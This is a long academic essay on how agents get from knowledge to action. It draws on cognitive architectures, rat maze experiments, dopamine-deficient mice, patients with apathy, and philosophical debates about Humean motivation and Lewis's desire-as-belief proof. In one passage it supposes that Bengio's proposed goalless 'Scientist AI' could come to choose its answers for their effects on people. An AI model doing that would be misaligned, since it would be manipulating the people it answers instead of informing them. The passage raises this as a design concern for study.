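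ACT-R learns these utilities from reward. After a reward, it moves the utility of each production that led to it part of the way towards the reward's value, much as the agents of Singh and colleagues updated their estimates. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a production's utility from 5 to 6. Unlike decision theory, which assigns utilities to outcomes, ACT-R assigns them to productions, so it can select a production without predicting what it will achieve. Most productions check the current goal before they apply, but recent versions of ACT-R do not require this. ACT-R therefore has a selection step for every action but does not guarantee that every action has a motive.

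The agreement between Soar and ACT-R is only weak evidence about brains. Both descend from earlier programs made of if-then rules, and any such program needs a way to proceed when several rules apply at once.

### Systems with knowledge but few goals

Two recent works apply the distinction between knowledge and motivation to AI systems. In his luccogzest essay, Beaudoin observes that some systems are extraordinarily good at using language but have little motivation of their own. Many can break a task into subgoals, but a person gave them the task. He contrasts them with an imaginary household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. The robot forms a new goal, to call for medical help, which is not a subgoal of vacuuming.

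In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treat the lack of goals as an advantage. They propose a "Scientist AI" intended to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference engine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

A Scientist AI could be said to select already, because it cannot examine every theory and must compute some things before others. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, conclude from the limits on computation that an autonomous agent needs a mechanism to control its reasoning. The same limits apply to a machine that only answers questions, so a Scientist AI would also need control mechanisms, as Sloman's claim implies. But a mechanism that selects the next calculation need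 not favour any state of the outside world, just as Kowalski's search strategies do not. Bengio and colleagues need the system to be goalless only in this narrower sense, and it would no longer be so if training led it to choose its calculations or answers for their effects on people.

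## Animals and patients that know but do not act

Edwin Guthrie and Edward Tolman took opposing sides in a long dispute about what rats learn in mazes. Guthrie thought that a rat learns links between stimuli and movements, so that the sight of a junction comes to set off a left turn. Tolman thought that a rat learns what leads to what, such as that the left arm leads to food. In *The Psychology of Learning* (1935, revised in 1952), Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory left the rat buried in thought. He argued that signs in the theory give the rat judgments and hypotheses but do not make it do anything, so the theory could not explain why a rat would reach the food.

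Guthrie's own theory has no such gap, because a link from a stimulus to a movement is already a control mechanism, whereas Tolman had to add one. Guthrie made this point in *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), about an experiment in which rats learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. According to Tolman, the string had become a sign of food. To explain the pull, he needed the further principle that an animal with an expectation tends to do whatever gets it to the expected object, or keeps it away, "given the proper conditions of motivation". Guthrie thought he could predict the pull without this principle, because the trainers had induced the rats to pull, for example by jiggling the string or smearing it with food, and afterwards the sight of the string was enough to make them do it.

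In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman accepted much of the criticism but still believed that a rat first acquires the expectation and then pulls the string because of it. He also argued that Guthrie could not explain "latent learning", in which animals learn a maze without making the correct turns much more often than the wrong ones. Neither point explains how an expectation makes a rat pull the string.

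Tolman could have replied that an expectation is partly a disposition to act. Ritchie's (1964) memoir, *Edward Chace Tolman*, notes that Tolman's terms for knowledge and purpose named ways of behaving, not events inside the animal. For this reason, *Ambivalent Tolman* calls it anachronistic to read his early work in the terms of modern cognitive psychology. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish defined a rat's expectation of food at a certain place roughly as follows: if the rat is short of food and finds its usual path blocked, it will take the path that points straight at that place. By this definition, a hungry rat that expects food cannot stay buried in thought. But the definition includes hunger as well as training, so training alone does not produce the run.

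Tolman eventually proposed an account of how expectations lead to behaviour. In *Principles of performance* (1955), the tendency to perform an act increases with the animal's need, the value of the goal it expects and how strongly it expects the act to lead there, and decreases with the work involved. New World Encyclopedia's *Edward C. Tolman* describes this article and one from 1938 as his answer to Guthrie's charge, which it wrongly credits to Clark Hull, and as a forerunner of psychologists' later use of decision theory. Tolman largely concedes Guthrie's point here, because expectation is now only one of several things that determine what the rat does.

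### The test-operate-test-exit unit

In *Images and Plans*, the first chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) agreed with Tolman about what animals learn, but with Guthrie about what Tolman's theory left out. Psychologists like Tolman found it obvious that a hungry rat that knows where the food is will go there and eat. Miller and colleagues replied that the gap between knowledge and action looks smaller than the gap between stimulus and action, but a theory still has to explain how the animal gets from knowing to acting. They made the same criticism of Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees and assumed that an animal that had grasped a situation would behave appropriately.

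To connect knowledge with action, they proposed the *test-operate-test-exit unit*. A carpenter hammering in a nail tests whether its head sticks up. If it does, he hits it and tests again, and he stops when the head is flush with the wood. The unit works like a thermostat, except that the test can be of any kind. Units can also contain other units. Hitting the nail, for example, consists of lifting the hammer and bringing it down, each with its own test of where the hammer is.

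Miller and colleagues distinguished three things that might pass from one step of the unit to the next: energy, information and control. They used "control" to mean the order in which the steps take place. The carpenter's first test gives him the information that the nail sticks up, and control then passes to the hammering. If control did not pass, he would know that the nail stuck up but would not hammer it.

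The unit explains how an agent continues an activity and when it stops, but not why the activity begins. A carpenter on his way to lunch can see the same nail and leave it. Miller and colleagues answered that living people are always carrying out some plan, so psychologists need to explain only how people select which plan to carry out. But some patients with brain damage are awake and able to move, yet seem to carry out hardly any plans for hours.

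### What unfed rats had learned

Hugh Blodgett, working in Tolman's laboratory, published the first latent learning experiment in 1929. Tolman and Honzik repeated it in 1930 with more rats and a larger maze, which had a blind alley at each of its 14 junctions. Every rat was hungry and ran the maze once a day. Tolman and Honzik counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley.

| Group | Days 1 to 10 | Days 11 to 17 | Errors |
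|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Food at the end | Food at the end | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell only a little |
| Fed from day 11 | No food | Food at the end | Fell only a little at first, then sharply on day 12 |

The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so the food could not affect their running until day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well that day as the rats that had found food every day. One meal at the end of the maze could hardly have taught them the way past 14 blind alleys. They must have learned much of the route during the days without food, when their behaviour showed little sign of it.

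Tolman and Honzik's experiment shows that rats can know more about a maze than they use, but it supports the mechanism thesis less than it seems to. The rats in the third group were as hungry on day 10 as on day 12, but by day 12 they had discovered food at the end of the maze. The experiment therefore changed what the rats knew, rather than keeping their knowledge the same and changing what they wanted. The rats were also active before day 11, since they walked through the maze every day.

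Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt came closer to the necessary comparison by using a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They gave rats as much food and water as they wanted, then ran them four times a day for seven days, twice to each side. After each run, the rat went to a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left. Both groups had had the same chance to learn the maze, but one now lacked food and the other lacked water. These groups are the closest living equivalent of the two robot rats that share a table of probabilities but have different selectors.

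In a 1946 study, Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When they later made the rats hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water side. One possible explanation is that a strong need stops an animal from learning about things that do not satisfy that need. Another is that the rats had learned where the food was, but their habit of going to the water was stronger.

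Psychologists also disagreed about whether the rats in such experiments had learned without reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claim that the experiments prove beyond doubt that they had. A rat may find it rewarding to leave the maze or rejoin other rats, which could explain why even the group that never found food improved slightly. Some psychologists suggested instead that the rats improved because they grew tired of blind alleys. The dispute faded in the 1950s without a clear resolution.

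The evidence that rats store a map is also weaker than many textbooks imply. Tolman trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path to see whether they would take a shortcut they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that his result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcuts. This need not affect the argument about control, because a rat that has stored only a chain of turns still needs something to make it use them.

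### Mice that starve beside food

*Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic* (1995), by Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter, comes closer than maze experiments can to showing what happens when an animal has both knowledge and a need but lacks part of the machinery that connects them to action. Zhou and Palmiter altered the genes of mice so that the brain cells that normally make dopamine could not. The mice seemed normal at birth, but after a few weeks they moved very little and stopped eating. Without treatment, they starved even with food within reach.

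The treatment was L-DOPA, which the cells can convert into dopamine. Within minutes of an injection, the mice became active and ate more than normal mice. With regular injections, they grew almost normally. Zhou and Palmiter concluded that the mice had developed the brain circuits for moving and eating, and lacked only the dopamine to make them work.

Dopamine-deficient mice seem able to move well enough to eat even without treatment. In *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) found that a dose of L-DOPA kept the mice active for six to nine hours, during which they ate most of their food for the day. The mice had a second period of activity between 24 and 48 hours after the dose, when less than 1 per cent of the normal amount of dopamine remained in the striatum. They walked up to the food, sniffed it and chewed it, but ate less than a tenth of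 what they needed to survive. They could therefore perform each part of eating, but did not keep it up for long enough to stay alive.

Cannon and Palmiter also reported in *Reward without Dopamine* (2003) that dopamine-deficient mice still preferred sugar water to plain water, although they initiated drinking less often. If this preference shows that the mice valued sugar water more, they had kept at least some of their ability to value things.

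It is harder to test whether such mice can learn where food is without dopamine, because a mouse that does not move cannot explore a maze. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) solved this problem by giving some dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring their dopamine. They trained the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The mice on caffeine moved about but did not seek the food as mice on L-DOPA did. When the researchers later gave the caffeine-trained mice L-DOPA, the mice's choices showed that they had already learned where the food was.

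This is also latent learning, but Tolman and Honzik's rats lacked a fact about the maze, while the mice on caffeine lacked dopamine. An injection made the mice go to the food without giving them an extra fact or a better inference. We would expect this if the mechanism thesis is true and dopamine is part of the mechanism. The result fits less well with the idea that dopamine only provides energy, because the mice did not seek the food even when caffeine made them active.

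The experiments are less informative about the motive thesis. A starving mouse that ignores its food might have no motive to eat, or it might have a motive that doesn't affect its behaviour, as Prescott and colleagues' robot did at low levels of simulated dopamine. Nobody can yet measure a mouse's motives directly, and dopamine affects so many parts of the brain that removing it might disturb both the motive and its link to action.

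### Patients who act when someone asks them to

People can tell us more than animals can about what they know and want. In the early 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane began to describe patients who had lost almost all initiative after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three of these patients. After recovering from brain poisoning, all three had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving. They did very little when left alone but became active when someone prompted them.

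Laplane and Bruno Dubois named the condition in *Auto-Activation Deficit* (2001). A patient with auto-activation deficit hardly starts any activity, thought or emotional response without help, but responds normally or nearly normally to outside prompting. Patients may spend hours in bed or in a chair, awake but not bored. When asked what they were thinking about, they often say their minds were empty. French neurologists described a man who stood with his hands on a lawnmower for about 45 minutes, unable to begin mowing, and started as soon as his son told him to.

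The son gave his father no useful information about the lawn or the mower. The father already had his hands on the machine and presumably knew what it was for. Like McCarthy's advice taker, he still seems to have had a part that carried out instructions, but it acted on his son's instruction and not on whatever had brought him to the mower.

Clinicians establish that such patients are otherwise intact by giving them intelligence and memory tests and asking them to walk, grasp or copy a movement. Because every test is a prompt, this method can show that a patient is able to solve a problem when someone sets it, but not what happens in his mind when nobody does. If his mind is as empty as he reports, he fails to act because he has not made a plan, not because a complete plan fails to reach his muscles. In that case, the condition affects the control of thinking as well as movement, as we would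 expect if reasoning is an activity that something has to start.

Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues (2008) looked for the broken link in *Disconnecting force from money*. They compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit and damage to the basal ganglia on both sides with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. Everyone squeezed a handgrip in two tasks:

- In the instructed task, an instruction specified how hard to squeeze.
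- In the incentive task, people could win various sums of money, and squeezing harder won them more.

Schmidt and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in response to something that matters to her.

The patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their grip to the instructions as well as the people with Parkinson's disease did, so they understood the instructions and were physically able to follow them. Their skin conductance also responded similarly to the money. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' movements from their emotional evaluation of possible rewards.

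This is the best evidence from patients for a separate link between knowing what an act would bring and doing it, because the experiment measured both. It has two weaknesses. Skin conductance shows that a person has reacted to a sum of money, but not that she wants it. The patients also squeezed the grip in both tasks and failed only to adjust their effort to the reward, which is a narrower fault than failing to act at all.

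A case from 2013 links these patients to the mice. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues) describes a man who became very apathetic after strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. The prospect of money had unusually little effect on his eye movements in a test of speed. When he took a drug that imitates dopamine, he became more sensitive to reward and less apathetic. One patient cannot establish a general rule, but neither the strokes nor the drug gave him new beliefs about money.

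### A man who could list his options

*Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes a patient known as EVR. He was an accountant with a family and a responsible job until surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, along with part of the brain around it. After the operation, he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt after going into business with a man his friends had warned him about, and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, and even drive to each one to see how busy it was, yet still be unable to choose where to have dinner.

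In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had forgotten how social life works or could no longer foresee what his choices would lead to. He did as well as healthy people or better when asked to think of possible responses to social problems described to him, predict the consequences and work out the steps towards a goal, and when tested on moral reasoning. Antonio Damasio recalled in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that EVR, after producing a long list of good options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

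In the restaurant example, EVR resembles Blackburn's Tortoise, which accepts every reason for choosing lettuce and still does not choose. More facts about the menus did not help him. But unlike Laplane's inert patients, he drove to the restaurants, married and started businesses, so something in him was selecting actions, often badly. His case therefore supports a narrower claim than the mechanism thesis: a person can know his options and their consequences and still lack a good way of choosing among them.

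Even that depends on how well the tests measured EVR's knowledge. In the laboratory, someone else described the problem, and he only had to talk about it. In daily life, he had to notice the problem himself, keep track of it for days and deal with people who responded to what he did. He might have reasoned worse in those conditions than in the laboratory. Saver and Damasio's results rule out the simplest explanation, that he had lost his social knowledge, but not the possibility that he often failed to use it when nobody asked him a question.

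### Objects that trigger their own use

Patients with frontal lobe damage may have the opposite problem from Laplane's patients, because they act for no apparent reason. In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who grasped and used objects he merely put in front of them. A patient who saw a jug of water and a glass would pour herself a drink. Another, given a pair of spectacles, put them on. When Lhermitte gave him a second pair and then a third, he put them on over the first.

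These patients recognised the objects and handled them skilfully. Lhermitte proposed that the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, connect what we see and touch with suitable movements, and that the frontal lobes normally restrain them. Without this restraint, the sight of an object is enough to make the patient use it. The patient still selects an action, since he picks up the spectacles and does not throw them, but his other aims no longer influence the selection.

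Lhermitte's patients may have thought he wanted them to use the objects. Some of them gave this as their reason, and a healthy person might also feel that a doctor who silently holds out a glass expects her to do something with it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) tested this in *The origins of utilization behaviour* by leaving objects within a patient's reach while they gave him other tasks. He interrupted the tasks to use the objects, although nobody had drawn his attention to them. This is difficult to explain as an attempt to please the experimenter, who had asked for something else.

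Utilization behaviour matters most for the motive thesis, which exempts only reflexes. A patient who puts on a third pair of spectacles has no use for them, yet the action takes skill and several movements, so it is hard to call it a reflex. A defender of the motive thesis could reply that the sight of spectacles creates a motive to put them on, much as the copier creates motives in Sloman's ball-rolling robot. An experimenter could test this reply by giving the patient a glass and a jug of water with a tight lid. A patient with a motive to pour the water should try different ways of opening the jug, whereas a patient with a fixed routine should tip the closed jug over the glass.

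### Energy, value or movement

These observations could have explanations that don't involve selection. The mice and the patients might be weak or tired, might no longer care about food or money, or might have a movement disorder that looks like a lack of initiative. Each of these explanations is right about some patients, so doctors have to rule them out one at a time.

Experiments give fairly clear evidence that an inability to move does not explain why animals lacking dopamine fail to act. In *Activation-induced restoration of sensorimotor functions in rats with dopamine-depleting brain lesions*, Marshall, Levitan and Stricker (1976) studied rats that had lost most of their dopamine and hardly moved. The rats swam when placed in deep water, so their muscles and the circuits that coordinate them must have been working. Szczypka, Kwok and colleagues (2001) reached a similar conclusion by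 restoring dopamine to one part of the striatum in mice that cannot make it. The mice began to feed themselves even though they still had some difficulty starting and coordinating movements, so this difficulty does not explain why they had starved.

Lack of energy is harder to separate from selection. Salamone, Cousins and Bucher (1994), in *Anhedonia or anergia?*, let rats choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm held more food but was blocked by a barrier 44 centimetres high. Normal rats usually climbed the barrier. After losing dopamine in part of the striatum, rats more often settled for the smaller amount of food in the open arm. Cousins and colleagues found in 1996 that similar rats still climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty, so they were not too weak to climb. Losing dopamine had changed how much the effort counted against the food. This changes how a rat selects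 between two acts that it can still perform, though it might look like a lack of energy to an observer.

Reviews of apathy, the general loss of self-started activity, also divide it into several kinds. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex–basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) distinguishes three. Some patients do not connect their emotions with what they are doing or might do. Others cannot work out a plan or keep it in mind. A third group, with auto-activation deficit, can feel and plan when prompted but do not start by themselves. *Neuroscience of apathy and anhedonia* (Husain and Roiser, 2018) goes further and divides motivated behaviour into steps that can each fail: thinking of possible actions, weighing their rewards against the effort, preparing and starting one, keeping going, and learning from the result. Two equally inactive people may therefore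 have failed at different steps.

These distinctions help doctors choose treatments, and they are a reason not to use "selection" as the name of a single part of the brain. They are a weaker objection to the claim that an agent needs control and selection mechanisms as well as beliefs. None of the steps after the first consists in having more factual information, so a fault in any of them can leave a person knowing what she could do but not doing it. A sceptic who blames energy or value is therefore still blaming part of the control mechanism.

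Failures at the first step are a more serious problem for anyone who uses these patients as evidence. If a man never thinks of mowing the lawn, his knowledge of lawnmowers stays in memory and he never considers it, so someone could still hold that the thought would move him without help if it came to mind. The man with his hands on the mower is a counterexample only if he was thinking of mowing at the time. Neurologists could find out by interrupting such patients at random moments and asking what they had in mind, although the question might itself prompt the thought it was meant to detect.

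## Whether beliefs about what is good can start action

According to the Humean thesis, no belief can motivate a person without a separate desire. This includes the belief that an act would be good, which seems more likely than other beliefs to motivate a person on its own.

In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1999, first published in 1988) describes a case that seems to count against the thesis. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. One member is an old friend of Neiss, who is friendly, fair and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The friend votes for Meane because she believes that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. Her belief seems to have overridden her desires.

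Lewis, who took the Humean side, replied that she has two kinds of desire. Her desire to work with Neiss is "warm" because she enjoys the prospect, while her desire to hire the best candidate is "cold" but can still move her. Hume had already allowed for cold desires, since his calm passions include a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such".

The weakness of this reply is that it works for any case in which someone acts on a judgment. If Humeans may add a cold desire whenever they need one, no example could count against them, so they need an argument that the desire must be there.

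### Hume's arguments

Hume's main argument has three premises:

1. Reason does only two things. It compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas affects our actions only by helping us to discover causes and effects.
3. Discovering that one thing causes another does not move us if we are indifferent to both.
4. So reason alone never moves us.

An opponent can reject the first premise. If we can also discover by reasoning that an act is good, or that we owe it to someone, then reason has a third use, and the argument does not show that this discovery wouldn't move us. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume denied that we discover moral truths by reasoning, but one of his grounds was that morality moves us and reason doesn't. Using that ground here would make his argument circular.

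Hume's second argument is that passions do not represent anything. He claimed that when he is angry, he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, so a passion cannot conflict with reason. This is why he thought a man could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

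Hume's comparison of passions with height is hard to accept, because people are usually angry at someone or about something. Even if he was right that passions do not represent anything, his argument shows only that we cannot prove a passion false, not that a belief cannot cause one. He accepted that a belief can end a desire. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it once convinced that it tastes bad. Hume could explain this by a more basic desire for pleasant tastes, but his argument does not show that every such change depends on a more basic desire.

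### From goals to desires

Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the Humean view as fairly standard in the philosophy of mind, and Michael Smith as its most prominent contemporary defender. The argument in Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, does not depend on Hume's account of reason. It concerns the reasons that explain what someone does, whether or not they justify it. In simplified form, it runs:

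1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The second and third premises use direction of fit, which distinguishes a shopper's list from a detective's. The voter's goal is for Meane to get the job. When she notices that Meane does not have it yet, she keeps the goal and tries to change the situation by voting. On Smith's view, she therefore has a desire for Meane to get the job.

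Some opponents reject the third premise. PhilPapers calls them "besire" theorists, after a supposed state that is both a belief and a desire. Such a state should disappear when the person sees that the belief is false, but survive when she sees that the desire is unsatisfied. A single state could meet both requirements, though they may look incompatible, because the voter's belief and her goal concern different things. It could disappear if she learned that appointing Meane would not be good, and survive her noticing that Meane does not have the job yet.

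Other opponents can accept every premise of Smith's argument, because its conclusion does not specify where the desire came from, and the voter's belief might have produced it. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, argues that he neither highlights the central issue nor settles it in the Humeans' favour. Smith's argument by itself supports something close to the motive thesis.

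In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) notes that Smith's version of the Humean theory does not rule out reasoning from beliefs alone to a new desire. If such reasoning is possible, he says, "reason seems to be passion's master rather than its slave".

Smith wanted the weaker version because it helps with a puzzle about morality. Three claims seem plausible: moral judgments are beliefs, moral judgments motivate by themselves, and no belief motivates by itself. If all three are true, nobody has ever made a moral judgment. Smith's solution is that rationality can require a person who believes an act is right to desire to do it. The belief and the desire are still two states, and an irrational person can have the belief without the desire. Sinhababu's stronger version rules out this solution, so he has to give up one of the first two claims.

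### Beliefs that seem to motivate unaided

People often explain what they did by citing only a belief. When Charlie Crist was governor of Florida, he proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison and explained that he thought it was the right thing to do. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the action, because people do not always know why they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* repeats Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a shop because it has a mirror but never realises that this is his reason.

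In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that some desires, like hunger, simply come over us, while we arrive at others by deliberating. He agreed that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do so, but he thought the desire may merely follow from the considerations that moved them to act.

Suppose a woman of 30 realises that she will need money at 70 and starts to save. On Nagel's view, her desire to save may come from recognising a reason she will have later, rather than from an existing desire for her future comfort. A Humean would say that she had that desire all along. Both accounts explain why she saves, but they disagree about a second woman, who understands equally well that she will be poor and does not care. Nagel would find a fault in her practical reasoning, while a Humean would say that she reasons perfectly well but lacks a desire that most people have.

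In articles from the late 1970s, John McDowell used the example of a virtuous person. Suppose a kind woman at a party sees that her friend is upset and leaves with him. On McDowell's account, she sees his distress as a reason to go, and someone without her kindness would not see the situation in quite the same way. He denied that we must explain her leaving by a neutral perception of her friend together with a desire to help. We can add that she wanted to help, but only because the situation moved her.

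A Humean can ask why the woman at the party noticed her friend's distress when other guests did not. On Sinhababu's account, desires direct attention. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. Similarly, the woman may notice her friend's distress because she already wants him to be happy, in which case her desire explains her perception. McDowell could answer that her upbringing trained her to notice such things, and we could not tell which explanation is right by watching her at the party.

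Jonathan Dancy went further in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He held that a belief about how things are and a belief about how they would be if the person acted can together motivate without anything else. On his view, a desire is the state of being moved by these beliefs, not part of what moves the person. The voter, for example, believes that her department needs a better philosopher and that voting for Meane would supply one.

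However, she has a similar pair of beliefs about voting for Neiss, who would be a pleasant colleague. The rat at the junction also has one pair of beliefs about the food and another about the water. Dancy needs to explain why one pair moves the agent and the other does not. He could say that people respond to the better reason, but then something in them has to make them respond to it.

### Judging an act good and not caring

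Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that a belief about what is good does not always move a person to act, as we might expect it to if it could do so unaided. He described a politician who once devoted himself to helping strangers but now cares about little beyond his family and friends, though he still thinks that helping strangers would be good. Stocker also mentioned tiredness, illness and despair as causes of such a change, and Smith used depression in the same way in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

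Unlike patients with auto-activation deficit, these people may start many other activities without prompting. They are a problem for anti-Humeans because their belief stays the same while their motivation disappears. This suggests that the belief was never enough on its own, and Humeans conclude that the missing part is a desire.

An anti-Humean could deny that the politician still has the belief, but this is hard to maintain if the politician can defend it as well as ever and is ashamed that it no longer moves him. Smith's better response is to accept that the politician has the belief, but hold that he is irrational not to be moved by it.

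Dancy replied instead that a state may be able to motivate by itself without doing so on every occasion. Depression could stop a belief from having its usual effect, much as damp stops a match from lighting. A match must be dry to light, but we do not count its dryness as a second source of the flame. Similarly, if a belief motivates only people who are not depressed, that does not make their good health a desire.

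Humeans also have to allow that a desire can fail to lead to action. A depressed woman may long to see her friends and still not phone them. The case of the listless politician therefore shows that a belief about what is good need not motivate the person who holds it, but it leaves open whether such a belief sometimes motivates without a separate desire.

People may also be motivated to do something without judging it good. The philosopher David Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. A man who smashes his own guitar in a temper may see nothing good in doing so. If such cases exist, beliefs about what is good cannot replace desires in every action, even if they can in some.

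### An argument from how choices feel

Sinhababu defends the Humean theory as a truth about human beings, and does not claim that every possible agent needs desires. He supports the theory by appealing to how our choices feel. On his account, a desire moves us, directs our attention, brings pleasure when its object seems more likely, and grows stronger when we picture its object vividly. Desires come in two "flavours": positive desires, which lead to delight or disappointment, and aversions, which lead to relief or anxiety.

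Sinhababu applies this to a teacher who turns down a party to mark papers because he has promised to return them to his students the next morning. The teacher might well say that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do, which seems to count against the theory. Sinhababu replies that an aversion to breaking promises moves the teacher. This explains why the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious, whereas a positive desire would have made him disappointed.

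Another teacher in the same position never seriously considers going to the party and feels little emotion about the promise. According to Sinhababu, people who reliably keep their promises do not vividly imagine breaking them, so their aversion to doing so stays calm. He compares this with being offered $100 for his family if he jumps from a fourth-storey window. His desire to stay alive would make him refuse, but he would feel little fear because he would not picture the fall.

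An anti-Humean could explain the first teacher's choice by a belief that keeping the promise is right. Sinhababu argues that his own explanation is simpler. Both sides need aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees moves away, but anti-Humeans add beliefs about what is right as a second kind of motive.

Sinhababu extended the defence in a book, *Humean Nature* (2017). Critics of Humean theories, among them G. F. Schueler, Stephen Darwall and T. M. Scanlon, had suspected that the theories rely on an ambiguity in the word "desire". If it means any state that can cause action together with a belief about means, it is trivial that action requires desire, but if it means something more, the theory may be false. Sinhababu's list of desire's effects answers the charge of triviality well, because a state that moved someone to act without having any of the other effects would count against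 his theory.

But the teacher's anxiety shows only that he has an aversion when he decides, not that he had it before he judged that he ought to keep the promise. An opponent can accept that he has the aversion and hold that the judgment produced it. The argument from simplicity is then much weaker, because this opponent adds only a new way of acquiring a familiar kind of motive.

To tell the two views apart, we need a case of someone acquiring a moral motive that doesn't come from an earlier desire. Darwall described a woman from a sheltered background who sees a film about the hardships of textile workers and decides to support a boycott. On Sinhababu's theory, she could already have had an aversion to suffering, which the vivid images strengthened. Her distress during the film is consistent with that explanation, but also with the film having given her the aversion.

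### Lewis's proof

Lewis tried to refute one anti-Humean view with mathematics. According to the *desire-as-belief thesis*, a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. If we measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any proposition A:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is how much she wants A to be true, and P is her probability. Lewis combined this with an *invariance* rule, which requires that V(A) stay the same when she supposes that A is true, or learns that it is. Since the equation must hold after she supposes A as well as before, the two together imply:

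P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good)

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent. The trouble is that ordinary evidence can end their independence.

Suppose a woman's sister may move to Leeds. The woman assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that her sister will move and 0.5 to the claim that the move would be good, and she treats the two as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of these claims is true.

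| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The sister moves, and moving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The sister moves, and moving is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The sister stays, but moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The sister stays, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, the probability that moving is good was 1/2, whether or not the woman supposed that her sister would move. After the news, it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If she supposes that her sister moves, only the first two rows remain, and they are equally likely, so the probability is still 1/2. By the equation, she should want the move to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 if she supposes that it happens, which breaks the invariance rule.

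Lewis published this argument in 1996. His first proof, in 1988, was more complicated. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that making the equation approximate does not help, because evidence can make the two probabilities very different. At least one of the assumptions must be rejected, and Lewis rejected the desire-as-belief thesis.

### Replies to the proof

One could give up invariance instead. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. In that theory, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, and news we already have has a value of 0. The woman waiting to hear about a job gave an offer a value of 1. Once she has the offer, it is certain, so its value falls to 0. Lewis's proof fails if a rational person can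 break the invariance rule in this way.

Another problem with the simple equation is that it treats goodness as all or nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so the equation makes the value of saving her close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the equation can't give it a value close to 2 because no probability can exceed 1.

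Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person's desire for a thing matches its *expected* goodness. If there is an even chance that an act's goodness is 4 or 0, she should want it to degree 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. On this view, saving both friends can count for twice as much as saving one. The view may not avoid every result like Lewis's, since *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Stefánsson and Bradley still find Broome's thesis consistent with decision theory, provided that the content of propositions about value is not fixed.

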